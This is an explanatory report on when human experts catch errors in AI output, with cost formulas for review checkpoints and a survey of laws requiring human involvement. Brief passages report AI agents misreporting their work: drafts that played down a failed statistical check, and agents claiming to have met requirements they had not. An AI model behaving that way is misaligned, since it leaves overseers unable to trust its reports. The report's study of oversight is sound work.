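The new claims account for 12 of the extra errors and the new people for 6. Chance could explain some of the 12, because the two sets of claims are different samples, so the insurer should repeat the comparison in later quarters. A claims expert from outside both teams can then read the 6 drafts the teams disagree on. If the digital team missed a clause in the policy, it needs to know more about insurance. If it saw the problem and decided that the letter was good enough, the launch date is the more likely cause.

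On these figures, the insurer would get two thirds of the benefit by giving its builders better test claims. It would still need someone other than the builders to choose those claims.

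## Do experts catch AI errors at a checkpoint?

The figures for the insurer's checkpoint depend on the assumption that its experts catch 70 per cent of the wrong drafts they receive. In experiments, people checking AI output have caught between about a fifth and nearly nine tenths of its errors. Most of these experiments were in medicine and programming, and none were in a claims department.

### Doctors given wrong advice

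In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 50. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

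The AI in this experiment was simulated and was wrong about a quarter of the time, far too often for a product that hospitals would buy. Readers who noticed the errors had good reason to become suspicious, so a more reliable system might have misled them more. The drop in accuracy combines two effects, because a reader who gets a wrong suggestion is misled and also misses out on a helpful one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies and does not show how large or lasting the harm is.

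*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that compared decisions made with and without advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

Knowing about AI does not seem to be enough to protect experts from its errors. Sánchez reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed faulty advice from a language model. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the professional follows bad advice despite evidence against it. For example, a claims expert might approve a second excess even though the policy open in front of her shows it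 isn't due. In an error of omission, the professional fails to act because the AI did not prompt her. If the AI's draft doesn't mention that the customer was in hospital, the claims expert may never look up the exception.

A newer experiment found a much larger difference between junior and senior doctors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases. Each case described the scan in words and included an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was wrong half the time. The table shows how often residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy.

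| Residents and cases | AI estimate right | AI estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, all cases | 77% | 45% |
| Early-stage, cancers only | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced, all cases | 91% | 89% |
| Advanced, cancers only | 88% | 96% |

Each group had only ten residents, and each percentage for cancers comes from 25 answers. The advanced residents had almost no confidence in the wrong estimates, with a median rating of 1 out of 5, while the early-stage residents' median was 3.

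The advanced residents may have done better than the experienced radiologists in the 2023 study because the AI's answer was easier to check. The written case already listed the findings, so anyone who knew the rules could see that a low risk did not fit them. With a mammogram, the reader has to find the abnormality first. The insurer's double excess falls between the two in difficulty, because the rule is written down but the expert has to notice that two forms describe the same storm.

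### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a type of object. People missed 7 per cent of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did.

One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. Another, which a simple model can illustrate, is that they want stronger evidence before saying they found something.

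Suppose each draft gives the claims expert some impression of being wrong, which she could score. Scores for correct drafts average 0 and scores for wrong drafts average 2.5, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. She rejects any draft that scores above a certain bar. If a share *p* of the drafts is wrong and she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the best place for the bar is

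1.25 + ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / 2.5.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Catch rate | False overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 10.6% |
| 12.5% | 68% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 53% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 28% | 0.1% |

Her skill is the same in every row. She catches a smaller share of errors as they become rarer because, when nearly every draft is correct, most of her suspicions are false alarms, and she learns to ignore the weaker ones. That is the best policy if missing an error is as bad as overturning a correct draft. But a wrongly refused claim is worse than a few minutes spent on a sound letter. If the insurer treated a missed error as 19 times as bad as a false overturn, she should overturn drafts at the same level of suspicion when 5 per cent are wrong as she would when 50 per cent are wrong and both mistakes count equally.

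The insurer's rules for holding drafts also help, because they raise the share of wrong drafts in the experts' queue from 5 to 12.5 per cent. Hiding 50 drafts with planted faults and 50 correct ones among the 2,400 in the queue raises that share only to 14 per cent, so the test should give a fairly realistic catch rate.

Many experiments make errors much more common than they are in real work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer to study how a high share of cancers affects radiologists. In ordinary Swedish screening, radiologists find about five cancers per 1,000 women. AI output in experiments is often wrong a quarter or half of the time, so experts may well catch a smaller share of a good system's errors in daily use than the published rates. This inference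 comes from visual search, though, and reading a letter is a different task.

### When a team does worse than its better half

A checkpoint can reduce accuracy if the expert spoils too many correct drafts. If a share *p* of the drafts is wrong, the catch rate is *c* and the false overturn rate is *f*, the checkpoint increases the number of correct letters only if

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

This assumes that the expert corrects every error she catches and that every false overturn produces a wrong letter. If 5 per cent of drafts are wrong and she catches 70 per cent of them, her false overturn rate has to stay below 3.7 per cent for her review to reduce the number of wrong letters. If the drafter improves until only 1 per cent are wrong, the limit falls to 0.7 per cent, so a reviewer whose performance hasn't changed can start to add more errors than she removes.

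This may help explain the main finding of Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) overstates the result by describing teams as doing worse than either alone, since on average the teams did better than people without AI.

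A trial that Sánchez reviews shows the same pattern. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written diagnostic cases and those who couldn't scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians either failed to get the model's best answers or didn't accept them, which is the opposite of automation bias. However, they were using the model as an adviser, not approving its work.

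### Screening trials that counted the missed cancers

The best results for people working with AI come from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that standard screening or to screening in which AI first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk scans, and two read those with the highest risk.

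AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to Sánchez. The AI could still have caused radiologists to overlook certain cancers, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse, and it did. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

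An interval cancer is often one that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Few organisations count these joint misses, but MASAI did, among real patients with a realistically low rate of cancer. The trial is good evidence that AI can decide how much human attention a case gets. It does not show how often a radiologist overruled a wrong AI score, because it compared whole screening arrangements. The published results also don't cover deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

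The insurer could copy this design by having an AI judge decide whether one or two experts read a draft. In the Swedish design, however, a radiologist still reads every scan, while the insurer sends 7,600 letters a month that no expert has read.

### Approval steps in 280 research runs

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports one of the most favourable results for expert approval of AI work. The researchers had AI agents produce social science papers from four large datasets. In 100 runs, the agents went from question to finished paper without interruption. In another 100, fixed program code handled data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, method and publication. Three reviewers found critical failures in 72 of the uninterrupted runs and 16 of the others.

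The researchers counted a refusal to publish as a success. Of the 100 runs with approval steps, 35 used a method that the reviewers did not think could support a causal claim. At least 19 of those 35 were not counted among the 16 failures, presumably because the person in charge refused to publish them.

Counting a refused run as a non-failure is reasonable for a checkpoint, which is meant to keep bad research from getting out, but it is a poorer measure of how much usable research the system produced. At most 65 of the runs with approval steps met all the reviewers' standards, compared with 28 of the uninterrupted ones. That is still a large improvement, but smaller than the fall in failures from 72 to 16 suggests. An approver who refused everything would have had no failures, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the approvers rejected sound work. The reviewers were not supposed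 to know whether a run had approval steps, but a record that ended in a refusal would have shown that it did.

The two arrangements also differed in their program code, so the researchers did 80 more runs on two of the datasets to separate the effect of the code from that of the approval steps. They did 20 runs for each combination of code and approval steps.

| | With approval steps | Without approval steps |
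|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 4 failures | 7 failures |
| AI-written code | 9 failures | 14 failures |

Across both rows, failures fell from 21 in 40 without the approval steps to 13 in 40 with them. If the approval steps had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance a little more than one time in ten. The fixed code reduced failures from 23 in 40 to 11 in 40. The experiment supports combining approval steps with fixed code, but it is weaker evidence for human approval alone than one might expect from 280 runs.

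One case shows how a built-in check and an expert can work together. The agents wanted to measure the effect of a health insurance scheme by comparing rural Chinese residents, whom it covered, with city residents. The comparison is valid only if the two groups' health had been changing in the same way beforehand, and a check built into the fixed code showed that it had not. Early drafts of the paper played this down, and the agents tried to repair the method. At the last approval step, the expert in charge took the check's warning seriously and refused to publish.

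### People who oversee AI agents

The person overseeing an AI agent may not have watched the many steps that led to its finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks and had an obvious error in two others, which the supplied tests revealed. In the remaining two, the code passed the tests but had a silent error. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

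Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent errors for which there were results. One program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

| What the participant did | Silent errors |
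|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error after a relevant check | 26 |
| Fixed the error in another way | 2 |

Most people who missed an error had made some effort to check. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The insurer therefore can't find its weak reviews by asking experts how sure they are.

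The 39 per cent figure depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8 to 75 per cent. People may also check more carefully at work. One participant said they would have checked more if the tasks had mattered.

A better display may make reviewers faster and more confident but no more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied an agent that answers questions by browsing the web, such as how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The standard display lists everything the agent did, which participants found tiring to read. The researchers designed another that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people then judged answers using both displays, and half of the answers were wrong.

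Accuracy was 73 per cent with the standard display and 77 per cent with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. Participants caught errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The new display put a green tick beside any requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. With so few participants, only the larger differences are informative.

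Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who regularly use agents at work. Besides reviewing the result at the end, these developers set limits before giving the agent a task, worked out a plan with it and watched while it worked. They aimed for efficient oversight and accepted that it would not be perfect. Interviews cannot establish how many errors developers catch, and the coding experiment suggests that the developers may not know either.

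### What separates good results from poor ones

How often errors occur affects how many of them people catch, but the firm evidence for this comes from visual search. The closest evidence about AI is a comparison within the coding experiment. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, and over the whole experiment, participants did no better after an obvious error than before one. Still, the result fits what one regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

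Experiments, such as the work by Buçinca and colleagues that Ghanem cites, support making people decide before they see the AI's answer. Medical educators have adopted the idea in DEFT-AI, a supervision method described by Liu and colleagues in which trainees explain their own reasoning before they look at the AI's recommendation. It is less certain whether the practice helps experts catch a larger share of AI errors over months of routine work. Sánchez also recommends forming a view first, but says nobody has yet shown that it benefits patients.

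Giving reviewers more time would plausibly help them catch errors, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Participants in the coding experiment averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. But people who find an error then have to fix it, so some of the extra time may be a result of success and not a cause. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people different amounts of time. Nobody can check a letter properly in 15 seconds, but that doesn't show that 20 minutes would be better than ten.

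The evidence that expertise helps people catch AI errors is more consistent. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Skill in the task also helped in the mammography experiments, but the most experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These studies compared people who already differed in skill, so other differences between the groups could explain the results.

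Experts may also lose skill by working with AI. Sánchez reports that in one study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so other changes could explain the drop. If AI use did cause it, a checkpoint could weaken the expertise it depends on.

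The evidence available to the reviewer probably matters as much as any of the factors above. Liu and colleagues report that people defer to AI more when its answer is hard to verify, and that its explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. In colonoscopy, by contrast, software points to a possible growth that the doctor can look at immediately. In a trial with 685 patients, the software raised the share of examinations that found at least one precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

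Evidence against a wrong answer is often available if somebody looks for it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model made these judgements, and the study included no human reviewers. It also covered only failures, so it can't show how often similar warnings appear in runs that turn out well. But it gives some reason to think a reviewer would do better if shown the conflicting evidence rather than the agent's own account of its work. The insurer's experts already see a customer's other recent claims, and the software could also highlight any with the same date as the draft.

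## Which decisions justify a checkpoint?

Better evidence helps an expert catch errors, but her time still costs money and she will sometimes introduce errors into a correct draft. A checkpoint is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the expense of her time and the harm from the errors she introduces.

### The sum for one draft

Let *p* be the chance that a draft is wrong, *c* the expert's catch rate and *L* the loss from an error that gets through. Reviewing the draft then prevents an average loss of *p* × *c* × *L*. The review costs *r* in the expert's time. There is also a chance of 1 − *p* that the draft is correct, in which case the expert overturns it at a rate *f*, and each false overturn costs *M*. Review is therefore worthwhile if

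*p* × *c* × *L* > *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*.

Suppose the insurer's drafter has improved, and only 2 per cent of its 10,000 monthly drafts are now wrong. The experts catch 60 per cent of the errors, a smaller share than before because errors have become rarer. An error that gets through costs £1,000 on average, and a ten-minute review costs £6. The experts also overturn 1 per cent of correct drafts, and each of those mistakes costs £200.

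Reviewing a draft prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × £1,000, or £12, and costs an average of £6 + 0.98 × 0.01 × £200, or £7.96. The insurer therefore gains an average of £4.04 per draft reviewed. If it reviews every draft, it gains £40,400 a month and the experts catch 120 of the 200 errors.

The gain disappears if the catch rate falls to about 40 per cent. That rate is hard to exceed, since the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39 per cent of the silent errors in AI-written code.

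*L* is the hardest of these figures to estimate. It has to include customers' losses, because an insurer that counted only its own money would have no reason to correct errors in its own favour, such as deducting the excess twice. If the other figures stay the same, reviewing every draft is worthwhile only if *L* is at least about £663.

### Reviewing everything or only the riskiest drafts

Some reviews are worth far more than others, though an average may not show this. Suppose the insurer's software can select 2,000 drafts that contain 140 of the 200 errors.

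| | 2,000 selected drafts | Other 8,000 drafts | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 84 | 36 | 120 |
| Loss prevented | £84,000 | £36,000 | £120,000 |
| Cost of experts' time | £12,000 | £48,000 | £60,000 |
| Cost of false overturns | £3,720 | £15,880 | £19,600 |
| Net gain | £68,280 | −£27,880 | £40,400 |

Reviewing only the selected drafts gains £27,880 more than reviewing them all and takes 333 hours a month instead of 1,667, but it misses 116 errors instead of 80. On these figures, a group of drafts is worth reviewing if more than about 1.3 per cent of them are wrong. Only 0.75 per cent of the 8,000 unselected drafts are wrong, so they would be worth reviewing only if each missed error cost more than about £1,774.

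Real software may find a smaller share of the errors. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling online shopping data that sent 305 of 1,405 items to people. The AI model was right on 39.7 per cent of those items, compared with 68.0 per cent of all items. The items sent to people therefore made up about 22 per cent of the total and contained about 41 per cent of the errors. If the insurer's 2,000 selected drafts contained only 40 per cent of the errors, the other 8,000 would contain 120, an error rate of 1.5 per cent. Reviewing those drafts too would gain another £8,240, so leaving them unread would make sense only if the software found a larger share of the errors.

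A model's confident errors are especially hard to select for review. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which of a model's answers to financial questions a person should review. When reviewers could check 20 per cent of the answers, methods based on the model's output selected between 7 and 25 per cent of the confident errors, compared with about 20 per cent for random choice. Methods that examined the model's internal workings selected 26 to 40 per cent, but a company that licenses a model from a vendor usually can't see those workings.

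An organisation that reviews nearly every case depends less on selecting the right ones. The system in *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), which inspects industrial surfaces for defects, sent 237 of 270 test cases to people. It had made two errors, and both were among the 237. If each review cost £6, the organisation would spend £711 per error, even if the reviewers caught both. That might be reasonable for an aircraft part but not for a drawer handle.

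Reviewers also need to be more accurate than the system on the cases they are sent. In simulations for *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of AI in environmental work, the system was 92.7 per cent accurate without review. Sending some cases to reviewers who were right 90 per cent of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent, while reviewers who were right 95 per cent of the time raised it to 93.6 per cent. Review left overall accuracy unchanged when reviewers were right about 93 per cent of the time, which matched the system's own accuracy on those cases. The paper recommends estimating reviewers' accuracy from audited decisions instead of assuming they are always right.

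### Equal accuracy, different amounts of review

An organisation may prefer to set a target for how many decisions must end up right, and then work out how much review that requires. *READY or Not*, by researchers at Scale AI, measured this for 16 AI systems that audited hospital records. A typical question was whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system answered 750 questions and stated its confidence in each answer.

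The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, below which answers would go to a clinician. They then applied the thresholds to the other half, with a target of 76 per cent correct. To qualify, a system had to do well enough for the researchers to be 95 per cent confident that it would meet the target on future cases.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy, but people had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's. At 10,000 cases a month and £6 a review, GPT-5.4's extra reviews would cost £5,760 a month.

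Claude Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. Its confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for GPT-5.4. Across the 16 systems, accuracy on this task was almost uncorrelated with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A company that compares products only on accuracy therefore can't tell which will need more of its experts' time.

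The study's main weakness is that nobody reviewed the cases. The researchers instead assumed that clinicians would get 90 per cent of them right. GPT-5.4 would still have qualified if clinicians got at least 80.5 per cent right, and Claude Sonnet 5 if they got at least 67.7 per cent. The assumption also capped every system's accuracy with review at 90 per cent, and all 16 needed people to review more than 90 per cent of cases to reach a target of 85 per cent accuracy.

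Results at a single target can also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different levels of confidence, so the researchers had few thresholds to choose from and had to send every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and its confidence was the better guide, but it needed review of 61.9 per cent of cases, compared with 33.9 per cent for MiniMax, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. GLM-5.2 needed review of only 10.9 per cent and scored 76.2 per cent on the second half, but that score was too close to the target for 375 cases to confirm that the model would meet it. The insurer should compare products at several targets, using its own claims and the measured performance of its own experts.

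### When to review more than the sum suggests

A low average loss can hide a few very large ones. If 95 errors cost £250 each and five cost £15,250 each, the average is £1,000. The insurer could lower its costs by not checking drafts with a low average loss, but it should first separate out any that could leave a family without a habitable home. *READY or Not* allows an organisation to set a limit on rare, severe failures in addition to its overall target.

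Actions that could cause irreversible harm need a check beforehand. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that restoring an AI agent to an earlier state does not reverse a payment it has already made, and that the restored agent may pay again. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs the paper examined. The original error typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run, long before anything looked wrong. An expert who reviews only the finished work may therefore be too late, so the checkpoint has to come before the first action that affects someone outside the organisation.

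Some people are also entitled to a human decision even if the system is rarely wrong. In the sum, small savings on thousands of correct decisions can outweigh a serious wrong to one person, who may have had no chance to explain her circumstances. Kalkar and colleagues suggest criteria for deciding which AI systems need independent evaluation, which are also useful for checkpoints. Besides the severity and reversibility of the harm, they include the use of sensitive data, the system's autonomy, the number and vulnerability of the people affected, and whether those people can contest the decision.

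The sum also treats each error as a separate event, but one fault can produce hundreds of identical errors. Suppose a vendor's update makes the drafter misread a clause, and 100 of the 8,000 unselected drafts a month are wrong for that reason. If experts review a random 200 of the 8,000 and catch 60 per cent of the errors they see, they have a 78 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 100 in the first month. Before the update, reviewing those 200 drafts cost the insurer about £700 a month more than it saved, which is a small price for the chance to stop a fault that costs £100,000 a month. Once the insurer suspects such a fault, it should hold every letter of that type until the digital team has fixed the fault.

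### Five kinds of decision

Rearranging the sum gives the error rate above which review is worthwhile:

(*r* + *f* × *M*) / (*c* × *L* + *f* × *M*).

The table compares five decisions using invented costs. For all five, the assumed catch rate is 60 per cent and the assumed false overturn rate is 1 per cent.

| Decision | Cost of review | Loss from a missed error | Cost of a false overturn | Break-even error rate |
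|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply that promises money | £1 | £500 | £10 | 0.4% |
| Refusal of a large insurance claim | £6 | £5,000 | £200 | 0.3% |
| Refusal of a loan | £20 | £1,000 | £3,000 | 7.9% |
| Dismissal of an employee | £100 | £20,000 | £5,000 | 1.2% |
| Report sold to a client | £1,000 | £100,000 | £1,000 | 1.7% |

#### Promises to customers

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes how Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the airline's website excluded applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund.

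Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told the customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Business Law Today notes that the decision came from a tribunal, not a court, but is still a useful warning.

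The damages were small, but many customers could ask the same question. If 200 customers had received the same answer and suffered the same loss, the damages would have come to about C$130,000. Reviewing every chat reply would be too slow, but the insurer could hold replies that promise money or cover for review, and tell the customer that a colleague will confirm the answer. It should also have its validators compare the chat assistant's answers with the policy before launch, because correcting a wrong answer at that stage protects everyone who would have received it.

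Whoever reviews a complaint about an AI system needs the authority to put things right. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative looked at a screenshot of Moffatt's chat and admitted that it contained "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline still could not settle the matter.

#### Refused claims

Refusals have the lowest break-even error rate in the table because the loss is large and the review costs little. But a low-cost review can become so hasty that it is worthless. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the treatment, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process covered common, low-cost tests and took place after patients had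 received care.

The software matched codes and wasn't a modern AI system, but the lesson for checkpoints is the same. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could catch very few errors, and *c* in the sum was probably close to zero. The signature still made each refusal look as if a doctor had considered it.

#### Credit

The break-even error rate for loans is high because an expert who reverses a sound refusal may create a bad debt. Reviewers may be no better than the system at predicting who will repay. They can help more by checking facts, such as whether the lender has confused two people with the same name or recorded the wrong income for an applicant.

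Applicants often know about mistakes in a credit decision before the lender does. A good checkpoint for credit therefore gives refused applicants the main reason for the refusal and lets them submit new evidence and ask a person to reconsider. This costs less than reviewing every refusal, but it helps only applicants who know they can ask, so a lender should also review a random sample of refusals that nobody challenged.

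#### Dismissals

A mistaken dismissal does so much harm that careful review is worthwhile even when errors are rare. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that examines timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A manager then opens the employee's file and discovers that the employee is on legally protected leave.

The reviewer has to look beyond the data the software used. The timecards are accurate, so a manager who checked only those would agree with the software.

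#### Published advice

Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government, the Associated Press reported. The report reviewed a computer system used to penalise people on welfare. An academic found that the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to works that did not exist. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a generative AI model. The government department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

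A checkpoint would have been cheap compared with the fee. If a report has 150 references and each takes four minutes to look up, checking them all takes ten hours. The catch rate should also be much higher than the 60 per cent in the table, because a search for a nonexistent book will fail. Checking whether each source supports the argument takes longer and requires an expert, so a firm can have an assistant look up the references and keep the expert's time for judging the support.

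### Where the law requires a person

Some laws require human involvement regardless of the result of this calculation. Depending on the law, a person must decide every case, oversee the system, or intervene on request.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or if the individual has explicitly consented, but it must let that person obtain human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule by having an employee pass on the score.

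Britain loosened its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026. Companies now have more freedom to automate significant decisions but must still offer human intervention on request. These rules apply unless a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. If an expert at the invented insurer approved a refusal letter without reading it, that would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

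The EU's AI Act instead requires companies that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not generally require those people to approve each output. The high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding whether to dismiss workers. Home and motor insurance claims are not on the list. An amendment has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

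Some US states go further for medical claims. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has required that a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not an AI system, make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Individual review matters in light of the reports about Cigna, because a law requiring only a doctor's signature would let doctors sign denials in batches. California has also passed AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

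California's newest rule on dismissals is SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which applies from 1 July 2027. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or that nobody can corroborate. It must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision.

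The law has two weaknesses. First, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out, it does not define "primarily relies". In a dispute, though, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Second, the law allows the reviewer to corroborate a decision with the same data the system used. In the timecard example, a manager could arguably comply by rereading the timecards, and the employee on protected leave would still lose her job.

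Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). The vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators later removed a provision allowing workers to sue under the new law. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce it.

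The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $100, an employer that considered only this penalty would save money by skipping reviews unless it expected to pay the penalty in more than one case in five. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, so the financial risk is greater. Many employers may face this choice. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90 per cent of American managers reported having at least one tool for automated management.

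| Law | Decisions covered | What a person must do | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Intervene on request, if the decision rests on a contract or consent | Since May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Intervene on request | Since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk uses, including credit and dismissal | Oversee the system, with the authority to intervene | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
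| California SB 1120 | Medical necessity decisions by health insurers | Make the decision | Since January 2025 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Denials on grounds of medical necessity | Review each denial individually | Since July 2026 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal based primarily on an automated system | Corroborate the system's output | From July 2027 |
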